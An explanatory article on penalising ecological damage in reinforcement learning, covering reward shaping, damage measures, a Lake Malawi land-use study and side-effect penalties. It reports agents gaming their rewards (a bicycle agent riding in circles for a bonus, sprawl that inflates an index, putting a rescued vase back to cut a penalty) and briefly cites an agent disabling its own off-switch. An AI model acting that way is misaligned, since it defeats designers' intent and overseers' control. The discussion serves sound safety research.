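# Penalising ecological damage in reinforcement learning, and what it costs in task reward

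## What is an ecological penalty, and why would a learning agent need one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, the reward, over time. An ecological penalty is an amount that the designer subtracts from the reward in proportion to some measured harm to soil, water, climate or living things. Such penalties matter because agents might one day set fishing quotas, spread fertiliser or plan land use. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) described these uses as mostly proposed and not yet in operation. Nearly all experiments with ecological penalties have been run in simulation. The open questions are whether the penalties sustain an ecosystem and how much they reduce the agent's performance on its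 ordinary task.

### One agent and one field

Suppose an agent manages a hectare of wheat. Each week it observes the field's *state* s (soil nitrogen, moisture and crop height) and picks an *action* a, such as how much fertiliser to spread. The action and the weather both affect the field's next state s′, and the agent receives a *reward* r, here the value of any grain sold minus the cost of inputs. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

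Wildlife managers have worked with states, actions and feedback for decades. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the United States Fish and Wildlife Service has regulated duck hunting since 1995. The state is the abundance of waterfowl, the action is the annual quota, and each year's counts inform the next decision. A reinforcement-learning agent can repeat that cycle millions of times in a simulator before anyone applies its policy to a real marsh.

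The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of all its rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value at γ = 0.99 and about 35% at γ = 0.9. Expected return alone determines which policy is best. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites Sutton and Barto's standard textbook for the point that a reinforcement learning agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as it can in the long term.

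Some ecological damage lowers an agent's return even without a penalty. If heavy ploughing washes away topsoil, later harvests shrink and the agent earns less reward. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues give the example of a fishery in which the reward is the catch. No term protects the fish, but an agent that empties the sea has nothing left to catch, so one that gives enough weight to future catches may hold back. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) note in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* that the choice of time horizon by itself leaves harms out of the calculation.

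Nitrate pollution is different because it never reduces harvests on the agent's own field. Rain carries the surplus fertiliser below the roots and into a neighbour's well. Giving future rewards more weight doesn't help, because the damage never affects them. Two policies that sell the same grain at the same cost get the same reward, even if one leaches six times as much nitrate.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the general problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. A reward only for moving the box makes the robot indifferent to the vase, so it will probably knock the vase over if that is quicker. The paper adds that even a tiny advantage for the task can be enough to cause a major disruption of whatever the reward leaves out. Better learning won't fix this indifference. A stronger optimiser will, if anything,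 be more thorough about finding ways to produce an extra bushel of crops, even if a neighbour loses a well as a result.

### Putting a price on damage

Economists call the nitrate in the well an *externality*, an effect of one party's activity on others that market transactions don't reflect. Chapman, Xu and colleagues describe an externality in Delaware Bay in the 1990s, where fishers took more horseshoe crabs, migratory shorebirds declined steeply, and regulators stepped in. A reward that counted only the crabs caught would not have reflected the decline in birds.

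The classic remedy is a *Pigovian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges the polluter an amount equal to the harm. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) use a firm as an example in *LOPT*, a paper on learning agents that share an environment. The firm earns a profit u(q) from producing a quantity q, and its production has an effect x(q) on everyone else, which is negative in the case of pollution. Society's welfare depends on u + x, but the firm considers only u. With a tax equal to the harm, the output that is best for the firm is also best for society. They cite the carbon tax as a real-world example.

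An ecological penalty copies this into the reward:

r′ = r − λd

Here r is the *task reward*, which the agent receives for its job before any ecological term is added. The *damage measure* d represents harm, such as kilograms of nitrate leached in a week. Choosing a good measure is a separate problem. The *penalty weight* λ sets how much task reward the agent loses per unit of damage. The agent learns from r′ instead of r, and the learning algorithm doesn't need to change.

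An invented example shows what the weight does. Suppose the agent has three options for a season, with money in euros per hectare and nitrate in kilograms:

| Fertiliser | Task reward r | Nitrate leached d | r′ at λ = 2 | r′ at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 450 | 30 | 390 | −150 |
| 50 kg | 420 | 12 | 396 | 180 |
| none | 300 | 5 | 290 | 200 |

Without a penalty the agent spreads 100 kg. At λ = 2 it spreads 50 kg, and at λ = 20 it spreads none. It switches from 100 kg to 50 kg at a weight of about 1.7 euros per kilogram, and from 50 kg to none at about 17. Changing the weight between those two values doesn't change what the agent does. At a weight of 1 the agent would still spread 100 kg, and only its score would change.

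If λ equals the true harm per kilogram, in the same units as the reward, then r′ equals society's welfare and the agent's best policy is also best for everybody. That condition is hard to meet, because the thirtieth kilogram in a well may do far more harm than the first, in which case no single λ is right for both.

The analogy with taxation also fails in two ways. First, a tax is compulsory, whereas an ecological penalty exists only if the agent's developer chooses to include it. A farm that sells grain by the tonne has a financial incentive to set λ to zero. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that we can hardly expect AI built within an economy to be aligned with sustainability if the economy itself is not. Second, the two can differ in whose harm counts. Hua and colleagues define an externality, for learning agents, as an effect on *other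 agents* that the acting agent's reward leaves out. Under that definition, the death of a stream counts only if another agent in the simulation depended on it. An ecological penalty counts damage to the stream directly, through d.

Subtracting a penalty from the task reward is only one way to make an agent account for ecological damage. With a *penalty*, the agent can do any amount of damage as long as the task reward makes up for it. With a *limit*, the agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping total damage under a stated ceiling. With a *separate objective*, damage and task reward are measured separately. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, describes this kind of reward as a list of numbers with one entry per goal. People then choose among the resulting trade-offs.

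### A term that looks like a penalty and changes nothing

Designers also often add terms to a reward to speed up learning, which is called *reward shaping*. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate a well-known way this can go wrong by retelling the case of an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the bonus on every lap.

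Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids this. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, a *potential*, to each state, and for each move from s to s′ add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bicycle now gains for approaching the goal and loses for leaving it. To see why the term is harmless, add it up over three steps, with the usual discounting:

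[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that, for an episode of N steps, the shaped return is the original return plus γᴺ times the potential of the last state, minus the potential of the first. The agent can't influence the first state because it hasn't acted yet. If the term for the last state is zero, every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

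If the process runs forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials stay bounded, the last term vanishes because γᴺ shrinks to zero. If episodes end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Grześ shows what happens otherwise, using an agent that can finish in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1000. With shaping, the first brings 100 + 10γ and the second brings 1000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or roughly 0.1. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step takes back the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to take back its potential.

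The most natural first attempt at an ecological term has exactly this form. Let Φ be the fish stock in tonnes, so the agent loses points when the stock falls and regains them when it recovers. Take γ = 1 and a stock that starts at 100. An agent that fishes the stock down to 60 and then 20 receives −40, −40 and a final −20 when the season closes and the potential drops to zero. An agent that keeps the stock at 100 receives 0, 0 and −100. Both totals are −100. Over the whole episode, the term has no effect on which policy is best, even though it appears to punish overfishing at every step.

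Small departures from the formula do have effects, though perhaps not the ones the designer intended. If the final potential is left equal to the remaining stock, the agent in effect receives a bonus for whatever is alive at the end. That could be a sensible ecological term, but with γ = 0.95 and 50 steps, discounting reduces the bonus to about 8% of its value as measured from the start. If the designer forgets the γ and rewards the plain change in stock, the terms don't fully cancel. In an endless process, this leaves a small reward for the stock at each later step, equal to 1 − γ of its potential, or 1% at γ = 0.99.

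So a penalty meant to change behaviour has to subtract reward for damage without later steps adding it back. The term λd does this when d is the nitrate leached this week, or the stock lost this year with no credit for regrowth. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that lacks the potential form can change the best policy in some case. That is a risk when the added reward is only meant to speed up learning, but an ecological penalty is meant to change the best policy.

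The theorem covers only the best policy, so an agent that has not finished learning may well behave differently with shaping than without it. The theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the many current methods that revise the extra term during training, for which the guarantee needs further conditions.

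An ecological penalty can reduce task reward. The best policy without a penalty already earns the highest possible task reward, so if the penalty moves the agent to another policy, task reward can only stay the same or fall. It could rise only if the agent hadn't already learned the best policy.

### Whose harm, and whose values

People who want ecological penalties give two kinds of reason. One is that damage to ecosystems also harms humans. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), which is about training text for language models rather than reward penalties, traces this harm through pollination, the water cycle, disease regulation, soil and fisheries. It also stresses that a lost biosphere cannot be recovered, which makes damage a worse mistake than needless restraint. The other reason is that living things and ecosystems matter in themselves. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February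 2022)* (2022) carried a recommendation that statements of AI principles explicitly address the intrinsic value of nonhumans. By contrast, *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) calls itself "clearly anthropocentric" and values other entities only as a means of protecting human existence.

The fullest case for going further is *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics*, an anonymous submission to the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It tries to argue from premises that a human-centred reader already accepts. The paper reasons that AI should not harm humans, and that harming the biosphere harms humans, who depend on it as an organ depends on the body, so AI should not harm the biosphere. Its second argument is based on duty. If the biosphere has moral rights, then harming it is wrong whatever the consequences, and if it has none, a universal rule permitting the harm would still destroy the conditions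 for human life and so for anyone to act ethically. The paper defines harm as breaking natural cycles or damaging a system beyond its ability to regenerate. A predator killing an animal is part of such a cycle, so it does not count as harm.

The first argument is strongest for damage to the whole biosphere and weakens as the damage gets smaller. Many local losses, such as the loss of one beetle from one wood, may never harm anyone, and there the argument has to rely on intrinsic worth, which it was meant to avoid. It also supports a prohibition, which gives no value for λ. The paper is sceptical of optimisation in general. It questions whether optimising industrial farming or logging, even in apparently green ways, would help the biosphere in the long run, and favours using AI to understand ecosystems rather than manage them. Someone who holds this view might well regard r − λd as part of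 the problem.

One objection to both reasons is that a designer who adds an ecological term imposes contested values on everyone the agent affects. Gabriel argues that since people can't be expected to agree on the true moral principles, we should look for fair ways of choosing principles for AI, so that some people don't simply impose their views on others. Chapman and colleagues, in their paper on power, give the example of a fishery, where whoever defines the reward function can favour one group's interests over another's, and may be a private company with no mandate from the people who fish there. Supporters concede much of this. In *Beyond Human Values*, Morris and Peng propose a "Reinforcement Learning from Earth Feedback" that would draw on planetary-boundary data, sensors and Indigenous knowledge, but they admit that nobody can combine atmospheric carbon, extinction rates and freshwater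 loss into one signal without value judgements. A reader who commented on their post wrote of not knowing what the Earth wants, or whether it wants to stay the same or change.

The objection is a good reason to be open about who chose d and λ, and on whose behalf, but not a reason to leave the term out. Setting the weight to zero also imposes a view, that the neighbour's well is worth nothing. The objection is strongest where the case for a penalty rests on intrinsic worth alone. Nitrate in drinking water and the collapse of a fishery hurt identifiable people, so the human-centred reason is enough for damage of that kind.

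### Survival and task reward

Two measures show whether an ecological term has worked. *Survival* is how long the resource or modelled system stays above the level from which it can't recover, or within the boundaries the study set for it. *Task reward* is what the agent earned at its job, before the penalty is subtracted. The penalised score r′ falls as λ rises even when behaviour stays the same, so differences in r′ across weights mostly reflect the weights themselves. In the invented field, moving from λ = 0 to λ = 2 costs 30 euros of task reward out of 450, or just under 7%, and cuts the nitrate by 60%. Whether the well stays drinkable at 12 kilograms a season has to be checked separately, because the penalty alone doesn't show it.

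## How is ecological damage turned into a number?

An ecological penalty λd protects only what its damage measure d counts. Designers have based these measures on flows (emissions, leaching), stocks (fish, forest cover), the distance between an indicator and a danger threshold, and composite indices that give a whole landscape a single value. Several of the studies below reward good ecological condition instead of subtracting damage, but the measurement problem is the same.

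### Flows and stocks

A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the nitrate that leaches from a field in a week. Agents in *CropGym* (2021), a crop simulator, learn fertiliser schedules meant to reduce leakage into the environment. Flows suit a learning agent because the damage usually shows up soon after the action that caused it. But a flow doesn't measure how much harm has already built up, so the penalty λd is the same whether ten kilograms of nitrate enter a clean aquifer or a nearly spoiled one.

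Counting one flow can also worsen another. Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues (2025), in *BoreaRL*, simulated a northern forest growing on permafrost, which is ground that stays frozen all year. Each year the agent chooses how many trees to plant or thin and what share should be conifers. One reward is mainly for the carbon that the forest takes up, with bonuses for carbon already stored. The other is for keeping the ground cold:

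(cooling − 2.5 × warming) / 40, cut off at −1 and 1

Cooling is the heat that flows out of the deep soil over the year, and warming is the heat that flows into it, both in megajoules per square metre. The factor of 2.5 makes warming count for more because thawed permafrost often doesn't refreeze, but enough winter cooling still cancels any amount of summer warming. In a year without cooling, the reward reaches its cut-off of −1 at 16 megajoules of warming, and further warming doesn't lower it.

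Dsouza and colleagues varied the weights on the carbon and permafrost rewards. Agents trained only on carbon grew about 1,280 stems per hectare, against 1,000 to 1,020 for agents trained only on permafrost. Dense conifers take up a lot of carbon, but their dark canopy absorbs summer sunlight, so rewarding carbon alone can favour a forest that warms the ground. But the permafrost agents hardly improved during training, so their sparser stands are weak evidence about how to keep the ground frozen.

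A stock is the amount present at one moment, such as tonnes of fish or hectares of forest, so it reflects what has built up or been lost. It has a direct effect only if it appears in the reward, but in the fishery example from Chapman and colleagues, the agent only observes the stock.

Fish stocks are also hard to observe, and total biomass doesn't show whether the fish are young or old. The simulated manager in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) receives imperfect readings of total biomass and average fish weight. The average weight helps because a thousand tonnes of old spawners has very different prospects from a thousand tonnes of juveniles.

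Counting species avoids some of this but relies on a model. In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose which patches of sea around New Zealand to protect, and scored the results by the extinction-risk categories of 583 species. With no protection, 60 species ended up critically endangered and 12 endangered. The best plans cut those numbers to 5 and 0. The paper stresses that these are projections from habitat models. The study compared learning methods but did not test an agent without an ecological reward.

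Categories are also coarse. Quintero Ossa and colleagues ran each trained policy under ten patterns of disturbance, and each policy's category counts were the same under all ten. The disturbances were mild and there was only one climate scenario, so each species ended up in the same category whatever the pattern. Habitat may still have varied a good deal within each category.

### Distance to a boundary, and what may pay for what

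Losing ten tonnes of fish matters more when the stock is close to collapse. A boundary measure accounts for this by scoring how far an indicator is from a threshold, such as the point of collapse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021) uses ecological tipping points as one of its test problems for a similar reason.

*Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (Vrizzi and O'Neill, 2025) turns ecological damage into a number for a toy economy. The "Doughnut", economist Kate Raworth's idea, is the zone in which people use enough resources to meet their basic needs without overstepping planetary limits. The model has one environmental stock and one social indicator, both between 0 and 1. Its two policy settings are the level of consumption and how efficiently consumption produces social benefit. The environmental stock regrows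 each year, but if it falls below a critical level, it never regrows. The stock and the social indicator are each scored by their average distance above their own critical level over the whole run.

Averaging can hide a collapse. In an invented example, the critical level is 0.3, and the stock stays at 0.8 for eighty years and then at zero for twenty. Its average is 0.64, so the environmental score is +0.34 even though the resource is gone. A boundary measure also requires knowing where the boundary is, which Vrizzi and O'Neill do because they wrote the model, but the manager of a real fishery has to guess.

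With two or more indicators, the designer must decide whether a gain on one may pay for a loss on another. *Weak sustainability* allows it, so that a richer society can make up for a poorer sea. *Strong sustainability* doesn't. The formula that combines the indicators settles the matter, as three invented outcomes show. The weighted sum here gives each indicator a weight of one half, and a negative score means the indicator is below its critical level:

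| Outcome | Environment | Social | Weighted sum | Minimum | Doughnut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The weighted sum ranks C highest, although its environment is past the critical level. At equal weights, a social gain of 0.1 always offsets an environmental loss of 0.1. The minimum ranks C last, and no further social gain can raise its score above −0.10.

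The last column follows Vrizzi and O'Neill's own formula:

D = w·v + P × w·max(v, 0)

Here v is the list of scores and w the list of weights. P is 0 if every score is positive and −1 otherwise. (The paper's text gives 1 for the second case, but its formula produces −1, and the score works as described only with −1.) When every indicator is above its threshold, D is the ordinary weighted sum. When any indicator fails, D counts only the failures, so C's high social score adds nothing to D.

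This still ranks A above B. Inside the Doughnut, a social gain can offset an environmental loss right up to the edge. Vrizzi and O'Neill acknowledge that their score makes sure all objectives are met but "is not strictly consistent with strong sustainability". They used it to reward a simple learning agent that adjusted consumption and efficiency step by step, and the agent reached the Doughnut, although about 91% of randomly chosen settings fall outside it. They didn't train a second agent without the environmental score, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn from D, but not what D's environmental part changes.

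The minimum has problems too. If two indicators go from 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.3 and 0.3, the minimum doesn't change, so a healthy indicator can decline to the level of the worst one without penalty. The indicators also need a common scale, and rescaling one of them can change which counts as worst, so the choice of scale reintroduces a value judgement. When the minimum is used in r − λd, task reward can still outweigh the damage, as it can with any penalty.

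### Pricing a landscape: the Lake Malawi study

A composite index expresses everything in a single unit. The best-known example is *ecosystem service value*, the yearly benefit, in dollars, that people get from a hectare of land or water. In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, Yao (2026) trained an agent to raise this value by rearranging land uses in a 25 by 25 kilometre area on the lake's western shore. The agent has no separate task reward because its only task is to improve the index.

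The values originate with Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services*, who averaged valuations from around the world. Yao scaled the averages down to match a study of a wetland in southern Malawi, then raised the value of crops by 35% to represent regenerative farming:

| Land | Global average ($/ha/year) | Yao's value ($/ha/year) | Value in the reward |
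|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 5,567 | 246, raised to 332 | 0.22, raised to 0.29 |
| Built area | 6,661 | 295 | 0.26 |
| Trees | 5,382 | 238 | 0.21 |
| Rangeland | 4,166 | 184 | 0.16 |
| Bare ground | none | 0 | 0 |

The last column is Yao's value divided by the highest value in the study, 1,136 dollars for flooded land. That division cancels the local scaling, so the column depends only on the global ratios and the 35% uplift. If every dollar value were ten times larger, the reward would be the same, so the Malawian study has no influence on the agent.

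Those ratios are a weak basis for preferring a town to a forest. Costanza and colleagues explain that cropland and urban values rose so sharply after their 1997 estimate largely because hardly anyone had studied those values before. The standard deviation they report for tropical forest is 6,526 dollars, about five times the difference in value between urban land and forest. They call giving every hectare of a type the same value "a crude first approximation at best". They add that only dynamic models could assess more than marginal changes, and an agent that redraws a whole map makes large changes.

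Yao divided the area into cells of 500 metres and trained the agent on blocks of ten by ten cells. At each step it picks a cell and converts up to a fifth of it from one land type to another. It can't alter water or wetland, and a fixed rule stops it from adding crops or buildings next to water. The score V of a map is the land's value, summed over all cells, plus five spatial terms:

C(trees) + 4C(crops) + 2C(built) − 6P + 5B

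Each C measures *contiguity*, or how much land of one type clusters together. The formula multiplies the share of that type in each cell by its total share in the four neighbouring cells, adds up the results, and takes the logarithm of one plus the sum. The logarithm keeps very large blocks from dominating. P is a buffer penalty for crops and buildings beside water, and B is a riverbank bonus for trees beside water; both use a similar formula. The weight on P rises from 1 to 6 over the first 60% of training, so that the agent can learn which conversions increase reward before the penalty becomes large. The lake has more than 1,000 species of cichlid fish found nowhere else. No term counts them, so the shoreline terms, P and B, serve as a proxy.

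The reward at each step is the change in V. Without discounting, gains and losses along the way cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the total reward depends only on the starting and final maps. Felling a wood and replanting it leaves the total unchanged, because trees in this simulator appear as soon as they are planted.

Yao trained the agent for 1.5 million steps with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Yao also ran two *ablations*, repeat runs with part of the design removed. Without the spatial terms, the agent spread buildings aggressively across the map, which the index rewarded because built area had the highest value in that run. With the spatial terms back and crops at their ordinary value, buildings clustered and trees returned to the shore. The full version converted land mainly to crops. Yao judged these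 differences by eye from the maps, and the run without spatial terms also used different training settings, but the sprawl is what one would expect from the values.

The full version of the index still ranks inland forest below both crops and buildings. Turning a wooded cell into crops raises the land value by 0.08, and clustered crops have four times the contiguity weight of clustered trees. Trees covered only 0.3% of the area, so there was little forest to lose, but using the same index in a wooded district could do a lot of damage.

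### A learner that lost to a one-step rule

Yao compared the trained agent with a greedy method that tries every permitted conversion in the simulator and makes whichever one raises V most. On 24 test maps, the agent raised V by an average of 8.50, about 66% of the greedy method's 12.95. The greedy method raised V the most on every map, while choosing conversions at random lowered it by 4.82 on average.

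The greedy method plans only one step ahead, so its success means that most of the available score can be reached through a series of changes that each raise the score immediately. Nothing in the objective takes decades to grow or slowly washes away. Reinforcement learning is worth using when a good decision lowers the score now and raises it later, but this objective involves few such decisions, so simple search suits it better.

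The learner did worse than the greedy method mainly at the shoreline. Both finished with nearly the same land value, 27.59 against 27.66, but differed in the spatial terms. Multiplying Yao's figures by the weights shows that the buffer penalty accounts for about 2.1 points of the 4.45-point gap and missing riverbank trees for another 1.0, together roughly 70%. Both terms depend on where the water is, which the agent's observations don't include. The greedy method didn't need that information because it read the true score directly from the simulator.

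Yao suspects the missing water channel, but also lists unfinished training and the difficulty of exploring 2,500 possible actions as possible causes. The proposed test is to train a new agent to imitate the greedy method first and then let it learn on its own. If the agent catches up with the greedy method, the problem was the training; otherwise, the observations or the reward need improving.

The 66% is a share of a score, not of an ecosystem protected. Closing the gap would mean fewer fields at the water's edge, which is surely good, but it would also mean optimising more thoroughly for any errors in the land values.

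### Raising the index without protecting the ecosystem

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises this by defining the true goal G as the measure M plus a discrepancy ξ, and treating optimisation as looking only at cases where M is very high. G also rises to its maximum in the benign case, but falls to its minimum in the "strong" case because the highest values of M come from situations where the discrepancy is at its worst.

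*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the effect by how far the true reward falls from its peak by the end of optimisation. This calculation requires the true reward, which nobody has for a lake, although a simulator can supply it for a toy problem.

In Yao's simulated run without spatial terms, the agent raised the index by building a sprawl that Yao rated low for ecological realism. A rule against new buildings beside water was in force throughout, so the agent built elsewhere. Such bans work only for the places and actions they specify. Dsouza and colleagues penalised forests above 2,000 stems per hectare, implausibly large carbon stores and pointless actions such as thinning an empty stand. Each penalty similarly blocks one way of earning reward that the designers had already thought of.

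Damage can also be left out of the score because it comes after the scored period ends. *Playing games against nature* (Ermon, Conrad and colleagues, 2012) calculated the most profitable 33-year harvest plan for Pacific halibut in one part of the Gulf of Alaska. The plan was calculated directly from a model, not learned by an agent, and the objective was revenue, with no ecological term. For most of the period, the plan closed the fishery every so often to let the stock recover. In the final year it prescribed a large harvest, because no later year counted.

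The remedy is a *rolling horizon*. Each year the planner computes the best plan for the next 33 years, carries out only the first year, and then plans again. It never reaches the final year, so the last big harvest disappeared. Discounted revenue fell from 905 to 874 million dollars, or about 3.5%, but remained well above the 707 million that historical harvest rates would have earned under the same worst-case assumptions. However, fish still count only as future catch, and at the model's 5% discount rate, a loss 33 years away counts for about a fifth of the same loss today.

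For farms, a longer simulation can partly serve the same purpose. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) simulates crops, including perennials, over several years, so an agent's choices can affect its results after the first harvest. But a longer run can't reveal damage that the simulator leaves out, such as a polluted well in a model without groundwater.

Damage can also move outside the measured area. In a hypothetical example, an agent running a dairy farm is penalised for nitrate leached on its own land, so it stops growing feed and buys it from a farm upstream. The measured nitrate falls, but the river may be no cleaner. Yao's formulas allow a small version of this problem because they treat everything beyond the edge of each ten-by-ten block as empty. A field beside water in the next block therefore escapes the buffer penalty, though Yao didn't test whether the agent exploited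 this. Measuring a wider area helps with the block edges. For the dairy farm, the designer would have to trace where the feed was grown and get data about farms the agent doesn't control.

An easier safeguard is to track a second measure that the agent isn't rewarded for. Yao could have used evapotranspiration, the water that land and plants return to the air. By Yao's figures, converting rangeland to buildings raises the land's value in the index from 0.16 to 0.26 but lowers evapotranspiration by about 13%. Such a disagreement is a reason to look at the map before trusting the score. Yao did include a rule to end an episode if evapotranspiration fell too far, but set the tolerance at 100%, so the rule could never take effect. The check also becomes less reliable if designers keep adjusting the reward until the second measure looks good, because they are then optimising that measure too.

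## Can an agent be penalised for damage that nobody listed?

A hand-built damage measure leaves out whatever its designer didn't think to count, as Yao's land index left out the cichlids. A *side-effect penalty* is meant to cover such omissions without a list of forbidden changes. It reduces the agent's reward for changes to the world that its task did not require. In small test worlds, such penalties have prevented several kinds of damage that the task reward left out. None of the experiments below used a realistic ecosystem model.

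In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) divide the reward an agent ought to have into a part for the task and a part for everything else. The task part is fairly easy to write, but the other part has to cover anything that could go wrong, so designers are more likely to make mistakes in it. Because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, a penalty on large changes can roughly stand in for this second part. Amodei and colleagues reason similarly that a random change to a world we already like is more likely to be very bad than very good.

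This argument is weaker for ecosystems, because some are already damaged. If a marsh has been drained or a bay overfished, a penalty on change also discourages the agent from restoring it.

The penalty also has to let the agent do its job. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast an agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette. A penalty can allow it if the reward for the omelette is large enough. Most proposals have the form

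r′ = r − λ × d(s, b)

where d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state b. The designer has to choose the measure, the baseline and the weight.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If the quickest route from x to y takes N steps, then

reach(x, y) = γᴺ

The value of reach(s, y) is 1 if the agent is already at y, and 0 if it can never get there. When outcomes depend on chance, the formula uses the best expected value. The simplest penalty would be 1 − reach(s, b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum once the agent has done anything irreversible, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

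*Relative reachability* instead counts how much the agent has lost across all n states y:

d = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

Suppose a bog can be wet, dry behind a lowered sluice gate, or permanently dry because of a drain. From the wet bog, the agent can lower the sluice or dig the drain in one step. If it lowers the sluice, it can later raise it or dig the drain, but it can't undo the drain. With γ = 0.9 and the wet bog as the baseline, lowering the sluice reduces the reachability of the wet state from 1 to 0.9, because that state is now one step away. No other state becomes less reachable, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Digging the drain reduces the reachability of the wet state from 1 to 0 and of the sluice state from 0.9 to 0, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63.

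The exact calculation compares every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues say this is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, a toy environment of a few dozen squares.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which it doesn't have to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total change it makes to these values:

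P(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then learns from

r′ = r − λ × P(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could achieve on all the auxiliary goals by waiting one step. The penalty is meant to let a designer who doesn't know the correct reward keep the agent able to pursue many different ones. Spilled paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

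Suppose the bog agent has two auxiliary goals. One gives a point for every step the bog is wet, and the other for every step it is dry. With γ = 0.9, a point on every step from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, or 9 if the points start one step later.

| Action | Q for "wet" | Q for "dry" | P | P as a share of 19 | Cost at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the sluice | 9 | 10 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
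| Dig the drain | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

If drying the bog by either method earns a single task reward of 0.3, the agent nets 0.23 with the sluice and −0.09 with the drain, so it uses the sluice. A discount factor closer to 1 separates the two penalties more sharply. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is less than 0.01 for the sluice and still 0.34 for the drain.

AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve its goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover that. The drawback is that AUP also penalises repairs. Raising the sluice again adds another 0.07 to the bog agent's penalty.

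### Changed compared with what?

The choice of baseline matters most in places that change on their own, as every ecosystem does. Suppose a meadow holds 10 tonnes of plants in March and would grow to 100 tonnes by June if the agent left it alone. Let d be the difference in tonnes.

With a *starting-state baseline*, the agent compares the meadow in June with the meadow in March. It receives a penalty of 90 for doing nothing but can avoid the penalty by grazing off all the new growth, so a term meant to protect the meadow encourages the agent to strip it. The same baseline would encourage an agent to stop a wood from regrowing after a fire, or to keep migrating birds from leaving.

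An *inaction baseline* compares the state in June with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. Growth now incurs no penalty, and grazing incurs a penalty of 90. But this baseline creates a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Once the agent has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. An agent rewarded once for planting trees on a bare slope would have the same incentive to pull them up.

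A *stepwise inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, as AUP does in the bog example. The agent is penalised once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by undoing it. But the agent's past damage becomes part of the baseline. Once it has dug the drain, doing nothing would leave the bog dry, so the penalty gives it no reason to fill the drain in.

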